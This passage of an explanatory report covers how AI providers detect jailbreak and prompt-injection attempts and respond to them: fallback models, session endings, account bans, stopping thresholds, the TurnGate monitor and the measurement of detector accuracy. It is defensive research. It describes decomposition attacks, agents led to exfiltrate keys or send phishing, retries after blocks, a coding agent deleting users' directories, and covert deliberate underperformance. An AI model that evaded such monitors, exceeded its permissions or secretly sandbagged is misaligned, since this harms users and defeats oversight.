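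### Controlling what users can do with the answers

The third premise, that attackers can take answers away and combine them elsewhere, does not hold for everything an agent does. Sun and colleagues suggest restricted tools, isolated test environments and permission limited to a particular job. For example, a provider could let an agent scan only systems that the customer has shown it owns. Splitting the scan across several accounts would then not help an attacker, because each account would need permission for the same target.

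These controls work best when the harm requires the agent to act. They help much less when the user wants text or code, like the three routines in the invented case. Filtering the agent's answers would not solve this either, because each routine would look the same whether it went to an attacker or an honest programmer.

### The privacy and access costs of identity checks

Anthropic asks individuals for a physical, government-issued photo ID and may also request a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, holds the images, and Anthropic can view the records when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it does not train models on this data or share it for marketing, but may have to disclose it in response to a valid legal demand. When the checks began in April 2026, TechRadar reported that some users feared the companies would store their data and use it for other purposes.

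Identity checks reduce privacy by collecting an identity document, and they can also attach a legal name to an account's entire history, which may include medical questions, legal problems or confidential work. Connecting one person's requests helps a detector but also makes the record more revealing.

Some honest users cannot pass OpenAI's and Anthropic's identity checks. Neither company accepts a digital ID or a student card, and OpenAI accepts identity documents only from supported countries and territories. OpenAI says its staff cannot manually override a result, though people who fail keep their existing access and some can retry or appeal. Anthropic allows several attempts and lets users contact the company if those fail.

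Users can lose existing accounts after an identity check. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said they lost their Claude accounts after verification. Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

Universal identity checks seem hard to justify for ordinary use, because they would burden every honest user while an attacker could buy a way around them for a few dollars. Identity checks are easier to justify for narrow, dangerous capabilities that few people need, especially if the provider also checks what work a person is authorised to do.

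Sun and colleagues also mention privacy-preserving credentials, which could let people prove that they hold only one account without revealing their names. OpenAI's and Anthropic's verification instructions do not include this option. These credentials would reduce the loss of privacy, but people could still lend or sell them.

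## When to block a request, end a session or close an account

How a provider should respond to a detector's score depends on how likely an attack is, how much harm the response would prevent and how badly it would affect an honest user. In the earlier log-odds example, the probability of an attack is 6% after three suspicious turns. Closing the account at that point would nearly always punish an innocent person, but having a weaker model answer the next request might be a sensible precaution.

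### From added instructions to a closed account

| Response | What it stops | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Harmful detail in the next reply, if the model obeys | Carry on, perhaps without noticing |
| Refusal | One reply or one action | Explain, reword or ask for something else |
| Fallback | The stronger model's help with one request | Use the weaker model's answer |
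| Pause for human review | Every further step until someone decides | Wait and supply evidence |
| Ending the session | Further turns in that conversation | Open a new session |
| Suspending or closing the account | All use through that account | Appeal, or try to open another account |

The mildest response is to add instructions to the model's system prompt, the standing text that guides its behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company can do this when a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware. An honest user flagged by mistake loses very little. But the method only works if the model follows the new instructions, and a user who has already persuaded it to ignore its rules may be able to persuade it to ignore these too.

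A refusal is firmer but covers only one request. The user in the invented case received four refusals and still got the three routines.

Two further measures fall between refusing a request and closing an account. The first is a warning. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that for customers who connect their own software to Claude, warnings depend on the level of violations across the whole account. The second is removing a single tool. Before Anthropic released the feature that lets Claude operate a computer, it built an option to disable that feature for accounts with signs of misuse. Removing a tool suits agents because the user loses only the ability most likely to cause harm and keeps the rest of the service.

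Human review is the most accurate response if the reviewer can find out who authorised the work, but it is slow. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer's security team has seven days to answer an alert, and few people would leave an agent waiting that long. Pausing an agent for review is therefore practical mainly for rare, serious actions, such as deleting a production database.

### Fallback to a weaker model

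Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes how fallback works on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. When a classifier blocks a request in one of Claude's apps, the app sends the same request to an Opus model, shows a notice and labels the reply with that model's name. Blocked biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5, and blocked requests for offensive cybersecurity techniques go to the older Opus 4.8. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, which can trigger another fallback because the original request is still in the conversation.

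If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation until the user, not a reviewer, decides whether to edit the request or pick a weaker model. Developers who reach the model through their own software have to set up automatic switching themselves. Until they do, they receive only a notice that the model stopped.

Falling back to a weaker model prevents harm only if that model lacks the dangerous ability. Finding an unknown flaw in a widely used program may take the strongest model available, so falling back could make a real difference. But the three routines in the invented case are so ordinary that almost any current model could write them. Some requests get no fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning.

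A provider can use a fallback on weak evidence because a wrongful one does so little harm. At Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic expected fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. If the true figure were 5% and one session in 1,000 were an attack, at most 2% of the affected sessions would be attacks. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after the launch. The same question later received a normal answer.

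### Ending a conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its consumer chat apps. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) presents this mainly as a way to protect the model's welfare. In testing, Opus 4 showed a pattern of apparent distress when users sought harmful content, and it tended to end such conversations when it could. Anthropic was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but considered the measure an easy precaution to take. The announcement covers only those two models, and newer ones have since replaced them.

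Claude was meant to end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user had failed, or when the user asked it to. A reporter tried to trigger this for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, but the model kept chatting.

The feature is a weak barrier to jailbreak attempts because the user can immediately start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there on a new branch. Editing is more useful to an attacker who has spent ten turns building context, because it preserves most of that work.

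Ending a session can help an attacker if the detector checks each session separately, because the user's next session starts with no record of the refusals. A provider that ends sessions therefore needs to record the reason in the account history for use in later sessions.

### Account closures and appeals

Of the responses in the table, only closing an account also blocks the user's future sessions, at least until the user gets another account. Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of closed accounts. The latest totals, in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), are far higher than those in the report's January 2026 edition or in its predecessor, *Platform Security* (2025).

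| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2025, which the table omits, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals. Between the last two periods in the table, bans rose about eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it closed more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them.

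Anthropic's ban and appeal figures aren't enough to calculate a false-positive rate. In early 2026, about 0.4% of bans were overturned on appeal, but only 3.5% of banned users appealed. If the other banned users had been innocent as often as those who appealed, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. The true number is probably well below that, because innocent people have more reason to appeal and many banned accounts may belong to fraudsters who open them in bulk. The totals also include bans for using Claude from an unsupported country and for other breaches of the terms of service, and Anthropic does not say how many bans followed jailbreak attempts.

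Closing an account can cut its owner off from unfinished work. Anthropic lets banned consumers log in to appeal, delete the account and export their data, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. When it puts a whole organisation on hold, members whose own accounts are in good standing can ask for a review.

Closing an account works best when combined with measures against new accounts. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI banned the accounts of a group running romance and investment scams from Poipet in Cambodia, and also blocked new registrations. OpenAI learned of the group from WhatsApp, so it acted on outside evidence as well as the accounts' behaviour.

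### Weighing a wrongful stop against a missed attack

A provider can derive the point at which it should act from the costs of its two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a session is an attack, W the cost of stopping an innocent user and M the cost of missing an attack. Stopping the session has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, because it does damage only if the user is innocent. Letting it continue has an expected cost of p × M. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

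(1 − p) × W < p × M

which rearranges to

p > W / (W + M)

In the log-odds example, attacks start at odds of 1 to 1,000 and each suspicious turn multiplies the odds by four. If stopping an innocent session is as bad as missing an attack, the threshold is 1/2, and the provider should stop the session at the fifth suspicious turn, when the probability of an attack reaches 50.6%. If missing an attack is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1/20, and the provider should stop the session at the third suspicious turn, when the probability reaches 6.0%. About 94% of the sessions stopped at that point would be innocent, but the provider would still be right to stop them given how much worse a missed attack would be.

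If a missed attack did more than 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked request, the threshold for blocking would be lower than the probability that a user is an attacker before they have done anything suspicious. The provider should then withhold the capability from everyone it has not vetted. This could justify blocking a whole subject, as Anthropic did with most biology queries when it launched Fable 5.

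The same method works for choosing between responses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack does 100 units of harm. Fallback prevents 90 of them and does 1 unit of harm to an innocent user. Closing the account prevents all 100 but does 400 units of harm to an innocent user. Fallback is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above 1/(1 + 90), or 1.1%, which the session in the example passes on its second suspicious turn.

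Compared with doing nothing, closing the account would be worthwhile if the probability of an attack were above 400/(400 + 100), or 80%, which the session passes on its sixth suspicious turn. But the provider is already using fallback by then, so closing the account would prevent only 10 more units of harm and would do 399 more units of harm to an innocent user. It is therefore worthwhile only above 399/(399 + 10), or 97.6%, which the session reaches on its eighth suspicious turn. Using a mild response first raises the evidence needed for a severe one, unless the attacker is likely to return for something that fallback cannot prevent.

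The rule works only if p is a well-calibrated probability. A detector that treats every rewording of a request as independent evidence will reach any threshold too early. The losses from mistakes are even harder to weigh, because they fall on different people. After a wrongful ban, the provider may lose one subscription and the user a month's work, while a missed attack may harm people with no connection to either. A provider that counted only its own losses would give too little weight to an innocent user's access.

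### Wald's sequential test

The classical method for deciding while evidence is still arriving is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. It multiplies together the same ratios as the log-odds example. The running product starts at 1, and the test stops when it passes an upper or a lower threshold:

upper threshold = (1 − β) / α

lower threshold = β / (1 − α)

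Here α is the acceptable false-positive rate and β is the acceptable share of missed attacks. *ConSol* (2025), which applies the test to language-model reasoning, works through an example with α = 5% and β = 10%, where the upper threshold is 18 and the lower one is about 0.105. If each suspicious turn multiplied the product by four, it would reach 4, 16 and then 64, so the test would flag an attack on the third turn.

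No other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average if the observations are independent and follow the same distribution, but turns in a conversation do not meet those conditions.

The lower threshold is also a poor fit for a live session. If each ordinary turn halves the product, four of them reduce it to about 0.06, and the test would classify the user as innocent and end. CUSUM has no lower threshold, so ordinary turns don't end the monitoring.

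Wald's upper threshold ignores how rare attacks are. With α at 5% and β at 10%, a provider that saw one attack for every 1,000 innocent sessions would stop about 50 innocent sessions for each attack. To account for rarity and for how bad each mistake is, the provider can instead set the upper threshold at 1,000 × W/M. The threshold is then 1,000 if missing an attack is as bad as stopping an innocent session, and about 53 if it is 19 times as bad. The session reaches these thresholds on its fifth and third suspicious turns respectively, as before.

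A provider can check the Bayesian probability that a session is an attack after every turn without making that probability invalid. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on how many questions an evaluation of a language model needs, explains that the probability depends only on the starting odds and the evidence, not on the rule for deciding when to stop. If the provider's figures are right, at least half of the sessions it stops at a threshold of 50% are attacks, however often it checks. Checking more often can still lead to more wrongful stops in total, because each check is another chance to stop an innocent user.

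### TurnGate and the reply that completes the attack

The stopping rule treats every turn as the provider's last chance to act. In a decomposition attack, waiting may do no harm for several turns, because the attacker has no use for an incomplete set of pieces. Stopping achieves very little once the last piece arrives, so the best time to block is just before the reply containing it reaches the user.

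*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces TurnGate, a monitor designed to block the first reply that would give a capable person enough information to carry out a harmful aim. TurnGate reads the conversation so far, the new request and the model's proposed reply, then passes or blocks the reply. Two users who send identical requests can get enough information at different turns if the model gives one of them more detail.

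To train TurnGate, Shen and colleagues had an automated attacker pursue forbidden aims in chemistry and cybersecurity over many turns. An automated evaluator marked the turn at which the attacker had enough information to achieve its aim. They paired the resulting 8,000 attacks with 8,000 innocent dialogues that used the same technical vocabulary. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on the marked turns, then improved it with reinforcement learning that rewarded a block at exactly the right turn and penalised late blocks, blocks on innocent users and early blocks. The penalty for an early block could depend on how early it was.

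| Monitor | Innocent dialogues passed | Attacks missed | Attacks blocked early | Attacks blocked at the right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |
| Same model before reinforcement learning | 84.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| Same model trained on whole-dialogue labels | 60.9% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's requests | 64.8% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
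| GPT-5.2, reading requests and replies | 82.6% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

TurnGate stopped 82% of the attacks, half of them earlier than necessary. Blocking a real attacker early does no harm in itself, but it counts as an error because an honest user asking the same questions would look the same at that stage. Training on the exact turn clearly helped. A version trained only on whether a whole dialogue was harmful missed fewer attacks but blocked 39% of the innocent dialogues.

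The results do not show that reading the proposed reply caused the difference. GPT-5.2 missed many more attacks when it saw the proposed replies than when it did not, but the two versions also had different instructions, and the one without replies blocked twice as many innocent dialogues.

Blocking 17% of innocent users would be unacceptable in general traffic, but ordinary conversations should cause fewer errors because these dialogues were deliberately difficult. TurnGate did worse on unfamiliar subjects, missing 50% of cybersecurity attacks when Shen and colleagues trained it only on chemistry, compared with 21% when they trained it on cybersecurity. An attacker that could back up and try another route after each block succeeded 26% of the time with the smallest allowance of attempts, and nearly 68% with five times as many.

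A deeper difficulty is that the right turn to block depends on the user's aim. In the invented case, TurnGate should block the upload routine if the user wants a password stealer, but never if the user is writing a backup program. Like every other detector, the monitor has to infer that aim from the conversation.

Checking a whole reply before delivery also delays the first words the user sees. The provider can instead show the reply as the model writes it, but Sun and colleagues point out that a later block cannot take back what the user has already read.

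### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

An agent acts during a conversation, so a provider that stops it may be too late, or may leave a job half done. In July 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex deleted some users' home directories, which hold their documents and downloads. The Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua reported that this happened in rare cases when users had given Codex full access and switched off automatic checks. The agent was trying to set up a temporary folder and deleted the home directory by mistake. Although no attacker was involved, the case shows how little time a monitor may have, because the damage came from a single deletion and only a check before the command ran could have prevented it.

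Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records to a new database. It copies the records, deletes the old ones and then points the website to the new database. If the provider stops it between the last two steps, the website breaks, even though every record is safe. A *safe stopping point* is a moment when no action is in progress and the system works as it stands. This task has one just before the deletion and another after the website is updated.

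Whether to wait for a safe stopping point depends on what the next action would do. If the agent is sending customer records to an unknown server, the provider should cut the connection at once, because each second of delay releases more of them. If the suspicious request is for something the agent has not started, the provider can let the agent finish the database move and then refuse the request. In the stopping rule, the damage from an interrupted job adds to W, and the harm the agent could do before the next safe point adds to the loss from waiting.

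Ending a session may not stop tool calls that are already running. According to Anthropic's release notes, a November 2026 update to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, moves some tool calls to the background as soon as they start and gives Claude the result when they finish. These calls run on an outside tool server, which may continue them unless someone cancels them.

A smaller intervention is to deny a single tool call. The same update added a setting under which Claude Code denies any call that would otherwise wait for a person's permission, then continues the turn so that harmless work can go on. A determined user, or the agent itself, may then try to reach the same result another way, so the monitor has to treat the denied call as evidence when it assesses the next one.

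The provider must also deal with *credentials*, the passwords, keys and tokens that let an agent into other services. In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used flaws in OpenAI's systems to take over employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts. One employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's private code repository. C5N's *Hackearon cuentas de OpenAI con ayuda de Claude* reports that the researchers told Codex to propose a change there, which proved they could alter a file. OpenAI repaired its login system about 14 hours after their report and revoked the affected sessions.

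Whoever controls an agent's account can reach whatever the agent can reach. Closing the account does not cancel a leaked key, because another company issued it. The provider can disconnect the services that run through its own systems, but the customer has to replace the remaining keys. Revoking a key that other programs share will stop those programs too.

A sensible order is to block new tool calls, cancel background tasks, revoke access and then give the owner a record of what the agent finished and what it left unfinished. The provider should keep that record even if it closes the account, since an innocent owner will need it to repair any damage.

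### The rule applied to four people

The security engineer from the earlier example is testing her employer's application with permission. If there are again ten such reviews for every attack, the probability of an attack never rises above 9%. The provider should therefore never stop her if stopping a legitimate reviewer is as harmful as missing an attack. If missing an attack is 19 times as harmful, the provider should stop her at the fourth suspicious turn, when the probability reaches 6.7%. It would then stop about ten legitimate reviewers for each attacker.

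Switching to another model would disrupt a penetration tester's work less than blocking it, and verification could avoid both. Penetration testing on Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 may fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says organisations that already use Opus 4.8 through its Cyber Verification Program can get Opus 5 with fewer restrictions on security work, though the programme does not yet include Opus 5.5.

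In a prompt injection, the provider must judge separately whether an action is harmful and whether the user is responsible for it. Suppose a detector is 95% sure that an agent's attempt to upload private keys is part of an attack, and nine in ten such attacks come from instructions planted by a third party. The probability that the user is the attacker is then 9.5%. Blocking the upload is clearly right, but closing the account would usually punish the victim.

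The same caution applies to records of past blocks. Anthropic warns that its checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so material the user never typed can trigger a block. A rule that closed an account after a set number of blocks would penalise people who work with hostile material, such as an analyst who reads phishing emails all day.

A person in crisis may persist because they are distressed. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) notes that real users of medical chatbots push back after refusals, add urgency and invoke authority. A jailbreak detector would flag all three as suspicious. If ending the conversation with someone in danger is nine times as bad as missing an attack, ending it is justified only when the probability of an attack is above 90%. The session in the log-odds example does not pass that threshold until its seventh suspicious turn.

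Even above that threshold, ending the conversation is a poor choice if the model can withhold dangerous details and keep talking. Anthropic told Claude not to end conversations when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Anthropic also worked with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on how Claude should respond to people who talk about self-harm, so that it would not simply refuse to engage.

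The fourth person is a security researcher who uses the name log4j. OpenAI disabled log4j's account on October 23, 2026, about two days after log4j posted about gaining full control of a Samsung television at home. The notice cited "Cyber Abuse" and included an appeal button, according to the Vietnamese news site CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan" chỉ vì làm việc này* (2026). The researcher reported losing about $500 and said the work involved taking software apart on a personal machine, never looking for vulnerabilities. OpenAI has not confirmed which activity led to the ban.

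Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, later said that users should not lose their accounts just for reverse-engineering devices. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that he described such blocks as largely accidental and said OpenAI was fixing the problem. Reverse-engineering the software on one's own television is a common hobby that involves the same techniques intruders use, so it is weak evidence of an attack. If the account contained nothing worse, a refusal or a fallback would have stopped the doubtful task with far less disruption. Without OpenAI's records, nobody outside the company can tell whether the account contained anything worse.

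### Telling users why

Explaining a restriction helps honest users correct mistakes, but it also helps attackers learn what to avoid. In June 2026, Anthropic tried giving no explanation. Fable 5's 319-page system card disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help with some work on developing advanced language models, and that users would not be able to see when this happened. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

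*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling" and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Within 48 hours, Anthropic had apologised and replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic had a real reason for secrecy, which it gave in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to cover more ground, while a hidden one can be narrow and rarely affect honest users. Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would cause more false positives while the company improved its classifiers. Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning but still considers the hidden policy much worse, because even if it affected only a tiny share of requests, a far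 larger share of users would wonder whether an odd answer was deliberate.

That objection is stronger for agents than for chatbots. A researcher who receives deliberately poor code may build a month of experiments on it. A user who never learns of an intervention also can't appeal it, so the provider loses its best source of information about mistakes. Silent monitoring, such as Claude's self-assessment, avoids these problems as long as it doesn't change the answers the user receives.

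A provider can tell a user that it intervened, which broad category of rule applied and how to contest the decision, without revealing the score, the threshold or the triggering phrase. That is probably enough for a refusal or a fallback, but someone who loses an account needs more detail. In the forum post *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a customer whose whole organisation had lost access wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites were to blame. The post is unverified, but it describes a practical problem, since a customer who doesn't know what caused a ban can't avoid doing it again. Naming the session and the rule would let an innocent customer respond to the accusation, and an attacker would learn less from it than from hundreds of attempts made without penalty.

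Providers can also make jailbreak attempts more expensive. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before Claude has written anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. As of September 2026, it charged only for such requests about biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models, where its false-positive rates were lowest. Cybersecurity requests blocked before any output remained free. This spared security engineers from paying for the classifier's mistakes, but it let attackers keep probing at no charge.

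## Measuring accuracy

To choose sensibly between a refusal, a fallback and a closed account, a provider needs to know how often its detector is wrong. Accuracy, the share of cases a detector labels correctly, is a poor guide. If one session in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

Four figures are much more informative about a session detector: its detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, its precision at the service's real base rate, the number of turns before it raises an alarm, and the harm done by then.

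Detection rates have to be compared at the same false-positive rate, because any detector can catch more attacks by flagging more sessions. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Claude Opus 4.7 caught slightly more attacks than the plain average of turn summaries but also raised more false alarms, so the result doesn't show which is better.

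The tester should also choose the threshold on data that is not used for testing. When Pramod and colleagues used the same data for both, the measured share of well-timed alarms was about 12 percentage points too high on average.

### A million sessions

Suppose a service handles a million sessions, of which 1,000 are attacks. A detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent sessions. It raises 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so its precision is 900/10,890, or about 8%. In general,

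precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. With a detection rate of 90%, the formula gives:

| Base rate | Precision with 1% false positives | Precision with 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% |

Catching every attack would raise the precision in the example from 8.3% to only 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47.4%.

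Providers rarely know their base rate exactly, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on testing defences against impersonation and similar deceptions, recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates. It also suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. For an agent, that could mean checking before it makes a payment or sends a file outside the company.

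*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the same problem for intrusion detection software. In its example, a small computer installation logs a million records a day, 20 of them caused by two intrusions. If the software flagged all 20 and wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 innocent records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. Precision would fall to 58% if the software caught only 70% of the intrusive records, but to about 2% if it caught them all and wrongly flagged one innocent record in 1,000. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits how useful such software can be.

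Published test results look much better than this because attacks make up a large share of the test sets. The two-stage detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers* had a precision of 95.9% and an F1 of 0.94 on a test set in which 41.7% of conversations were attacks. With the same error rates and one attack per 1,000 sessions, its precision would be about 3% and its F1 about 0.06.

AUROC can be just as misleading, even though it does not change with the base rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors of compromised or abnormal agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. In the paper's own tests on prompt injection, a detector with an AUROC of 0.88 had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks.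 Another, with an AUROC of 0.94, had a precision of 24% but caught somewhat fewer attacks.

### Ending sessions automatically or asking a person

If the provider in the million-session example ended every flagged session automatically, it would stop 11 innocent users for each attacker. Under the stopping rule in the previous section, that is worthwhile only if missing an attack is more than 11 times as bad as stopping an innocent user. A provider might accept that ratio when the response is a fallback, or when the suspected attack seeks help with biological weapons, but it would be unlikely to accept it for closing accounts over suspected spam.

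At five minutes each, the example's 10,890 alarms would take a person about 900 hours to review. Reviewers may also stop paying attention, because 92% of those alarms are false. Axelsson cites studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false. When Axelsson wrote, nobody had run such an experiment in computer security.

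*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every alarm is costly when attackers are rare, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies, which allow a defender to wait before acting on an alarm. With an agent, a fallback could limit the harm during the wait.

A second check can make automatic action more reasonable. If it has the same error rates as the first and their errors are unrelated, it would confirm 810 of the 900 attacks and about 100 of the 9,990 false alarms, for a precision of 89%. But a second model that reads the same transcript will probably misjudge many of the same sessions. If it confirmed 30% of the false alarms, precision would be only 21%. Evidence from outside the transcript is more likely to correct the first detector's mistakes, as it did when Snowflake's reviewers cleared most of their 610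 flagged sessions.

### Rates per turn, session and account

A false-positive rate means little without its unit. If a detector wrongly flags each innocent turn with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags an innocent session of n turns at least once is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A false-positive rate of 1% per turn would flag about 39% of innocent 50-turn sessions at least once, and a rate of 0.05% would flag about 2.5%. Over 40 such sessions, even the 0.05% rate would flag 63% of innocent accounts at least once.

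Real errors tend to cluster, which slows this growth. If the detector flagged every turn in 1% of sessions and no turns in the rest, the session rate would also be 1%. A tester therefore has to measure the session rate directly, because a 1% turn rate is compatible with a session rate anywhere from 1% to 39% or more.

In the replay experiment from *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, the prototype detector wrongly flagged 11% of innocent examples when it read each one as a complete prompt, and 51% when it read them turn by turn without history. The comparison classifier's false positive rate rose from 10.7% to 100%. Compounding across turns was only part of the cause, because both detectors kept thresholds chosen for complete prompts. From the complete-prompt results alone, both detectors would have seemed usable.

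Providers' own figures also use different units. Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05% is a share of queries, while Anthropic forecast that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 users' sessions would fall back to a weaker model. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would affect nearly 5% of 100-query sessions. The two systems could therefore be equally strict, even though their figures look a hundredfold apart.

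### Turns until the alarm, and harm before it

Detection rate counts an attack caught at the start the same as one caught after the user has obtained everything they wanted. Averaging the number of turns until detection doesn't fully solve this, because the average usually leaves out attacks that the detector missed. This is why Qwen3Guard looked fast in the DeepContext test. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers* sets the alarm turn of a missed attack to infinity. That makes the average useless if any attack is missed, but it suggests measuring the share of all attacks caught by the first turn, by the second, and so on, which is better.

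Pramod and colleagues give credit for timing only when the first alarm falls within a *harm window*. In one of their synthetic runs, the window spans messages 25 to 68. The agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects the passwords that come back, logs in with them, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68.

In these tests, judges that detected attacks well did not always time their alarms well. With false positives limited to 10%, a judge that read the whole conversation caught 96% of decomposition attacks, but at best 17% of its first alarms fell within the window. A judge that first extracted relevant quotations and then scored them caught 93%, and half of its first alarms fell within the window. Some of the difference comes from where the window starts. The first judge often flagged the user's request just before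 the agent committed to it, which counts as too early but would be an excellent time to block an attack.

The window allows late alarms. An alarm at message 66 of the phishing run would count as well timed, although by then the agent has collected people's passwords and used them. A 10% false-positive rate is also lenient, because at one attack per 1,000 sessions, fewer than one in 100 flags would be correct.

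Measuring harm directly avoids some of these problems. Suppose one detector catches 90% of attacks, but on average only after 80% of the harm is done, while another catches 60% of attacks before any harm. If every attack would do equal harm if undetected, the first detector prevents 18% of the harm (0.9 × 0.2) and the second prevents 60%. Harm is hard to express as a number, but a tester can count the pieces of forbidden material a user has received, or the irreversible actions an agent has taken.

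### Attempts, successes and refusals

Detection rates also depend on how a dataset defines an attack. If the user in the invented case had given up after four refusals, the session would count as an attack in a dataset of attempts but not in a dataset of successful jailbreaks. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers* combines 24 sources in its test set and keeps each source's own definition, so its 92.1% detection rate covers a mix of attempts and successful jailbreaks.

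Changing which runs count as innocent can make a detector look better without improving it. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a synthetic collection of hijacked agent runs, and tested them on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo. One detector had an AUROC of 0.47 at separating successful attacks from innocent runs, which is no better than guessing. When the researchers added 4,987 failed attacks to the innocent class, the same detector's AUROC rose to 0.63, because it happened to give failed attacks lower scores than innocent runs.

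Labelling attempts and successes separately would avoid this. A provider could then measure how well a detector gives early warning on failed attempts, and how well it prevents attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

### Attacks that a detector can recognise by their wording

Synthetic attacks often share phrases that have nothing to do with what makes them harmful. Abbasi and colleagues found that five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of AgentDojo's successful attacks and in none of its innocent runs. A rule that searched only for those phrases had an AUROC of 0.998. In AgentDrift, the number "2026" appeared in 74% of the innocent training runs and 5% of the attacked ones, because different templates had produced the two groups.

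A simple classifier that weighed individual words and word pairs was almost perfect when trained and tested on the same benchmark. When Abbasi and colleagues trained it on AgentDrift and tested it on AgentDojo, its AUROC fell to 0.52. None of the five detectors they trained on AgentDrift did clearly better than guessing on AgentDojo.

Meta's AlignmentCheck, which uses an untrained judge, did transfer. It asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request, and it reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo with either of two models. Its precision was much less stable. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge and attacks making up 2% of sessions, precision was 32% on AgentDojo and 5% on AgentDrift. AlignmentCheck would also be little help against jailbreak attempts, because the harmful action is what the user asked for.

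Conversation length alone can reveal which conversations in a dataset are attacks. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, a dataset of 1,800 conversations, every attack has three user turns and every conversation in the comparison group has one, so counting turns separates the two perfectly. On their own synthetic sessions, a small version of Llama Guard 3 was also nearly perfect, but its AUROC fell to 0.70 on human-written attacks. In that second test, the attacks came from CoSafe and the harmless chats came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT, so a detector could score well by recognising the source.

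### Matched innocent requests and real traffic

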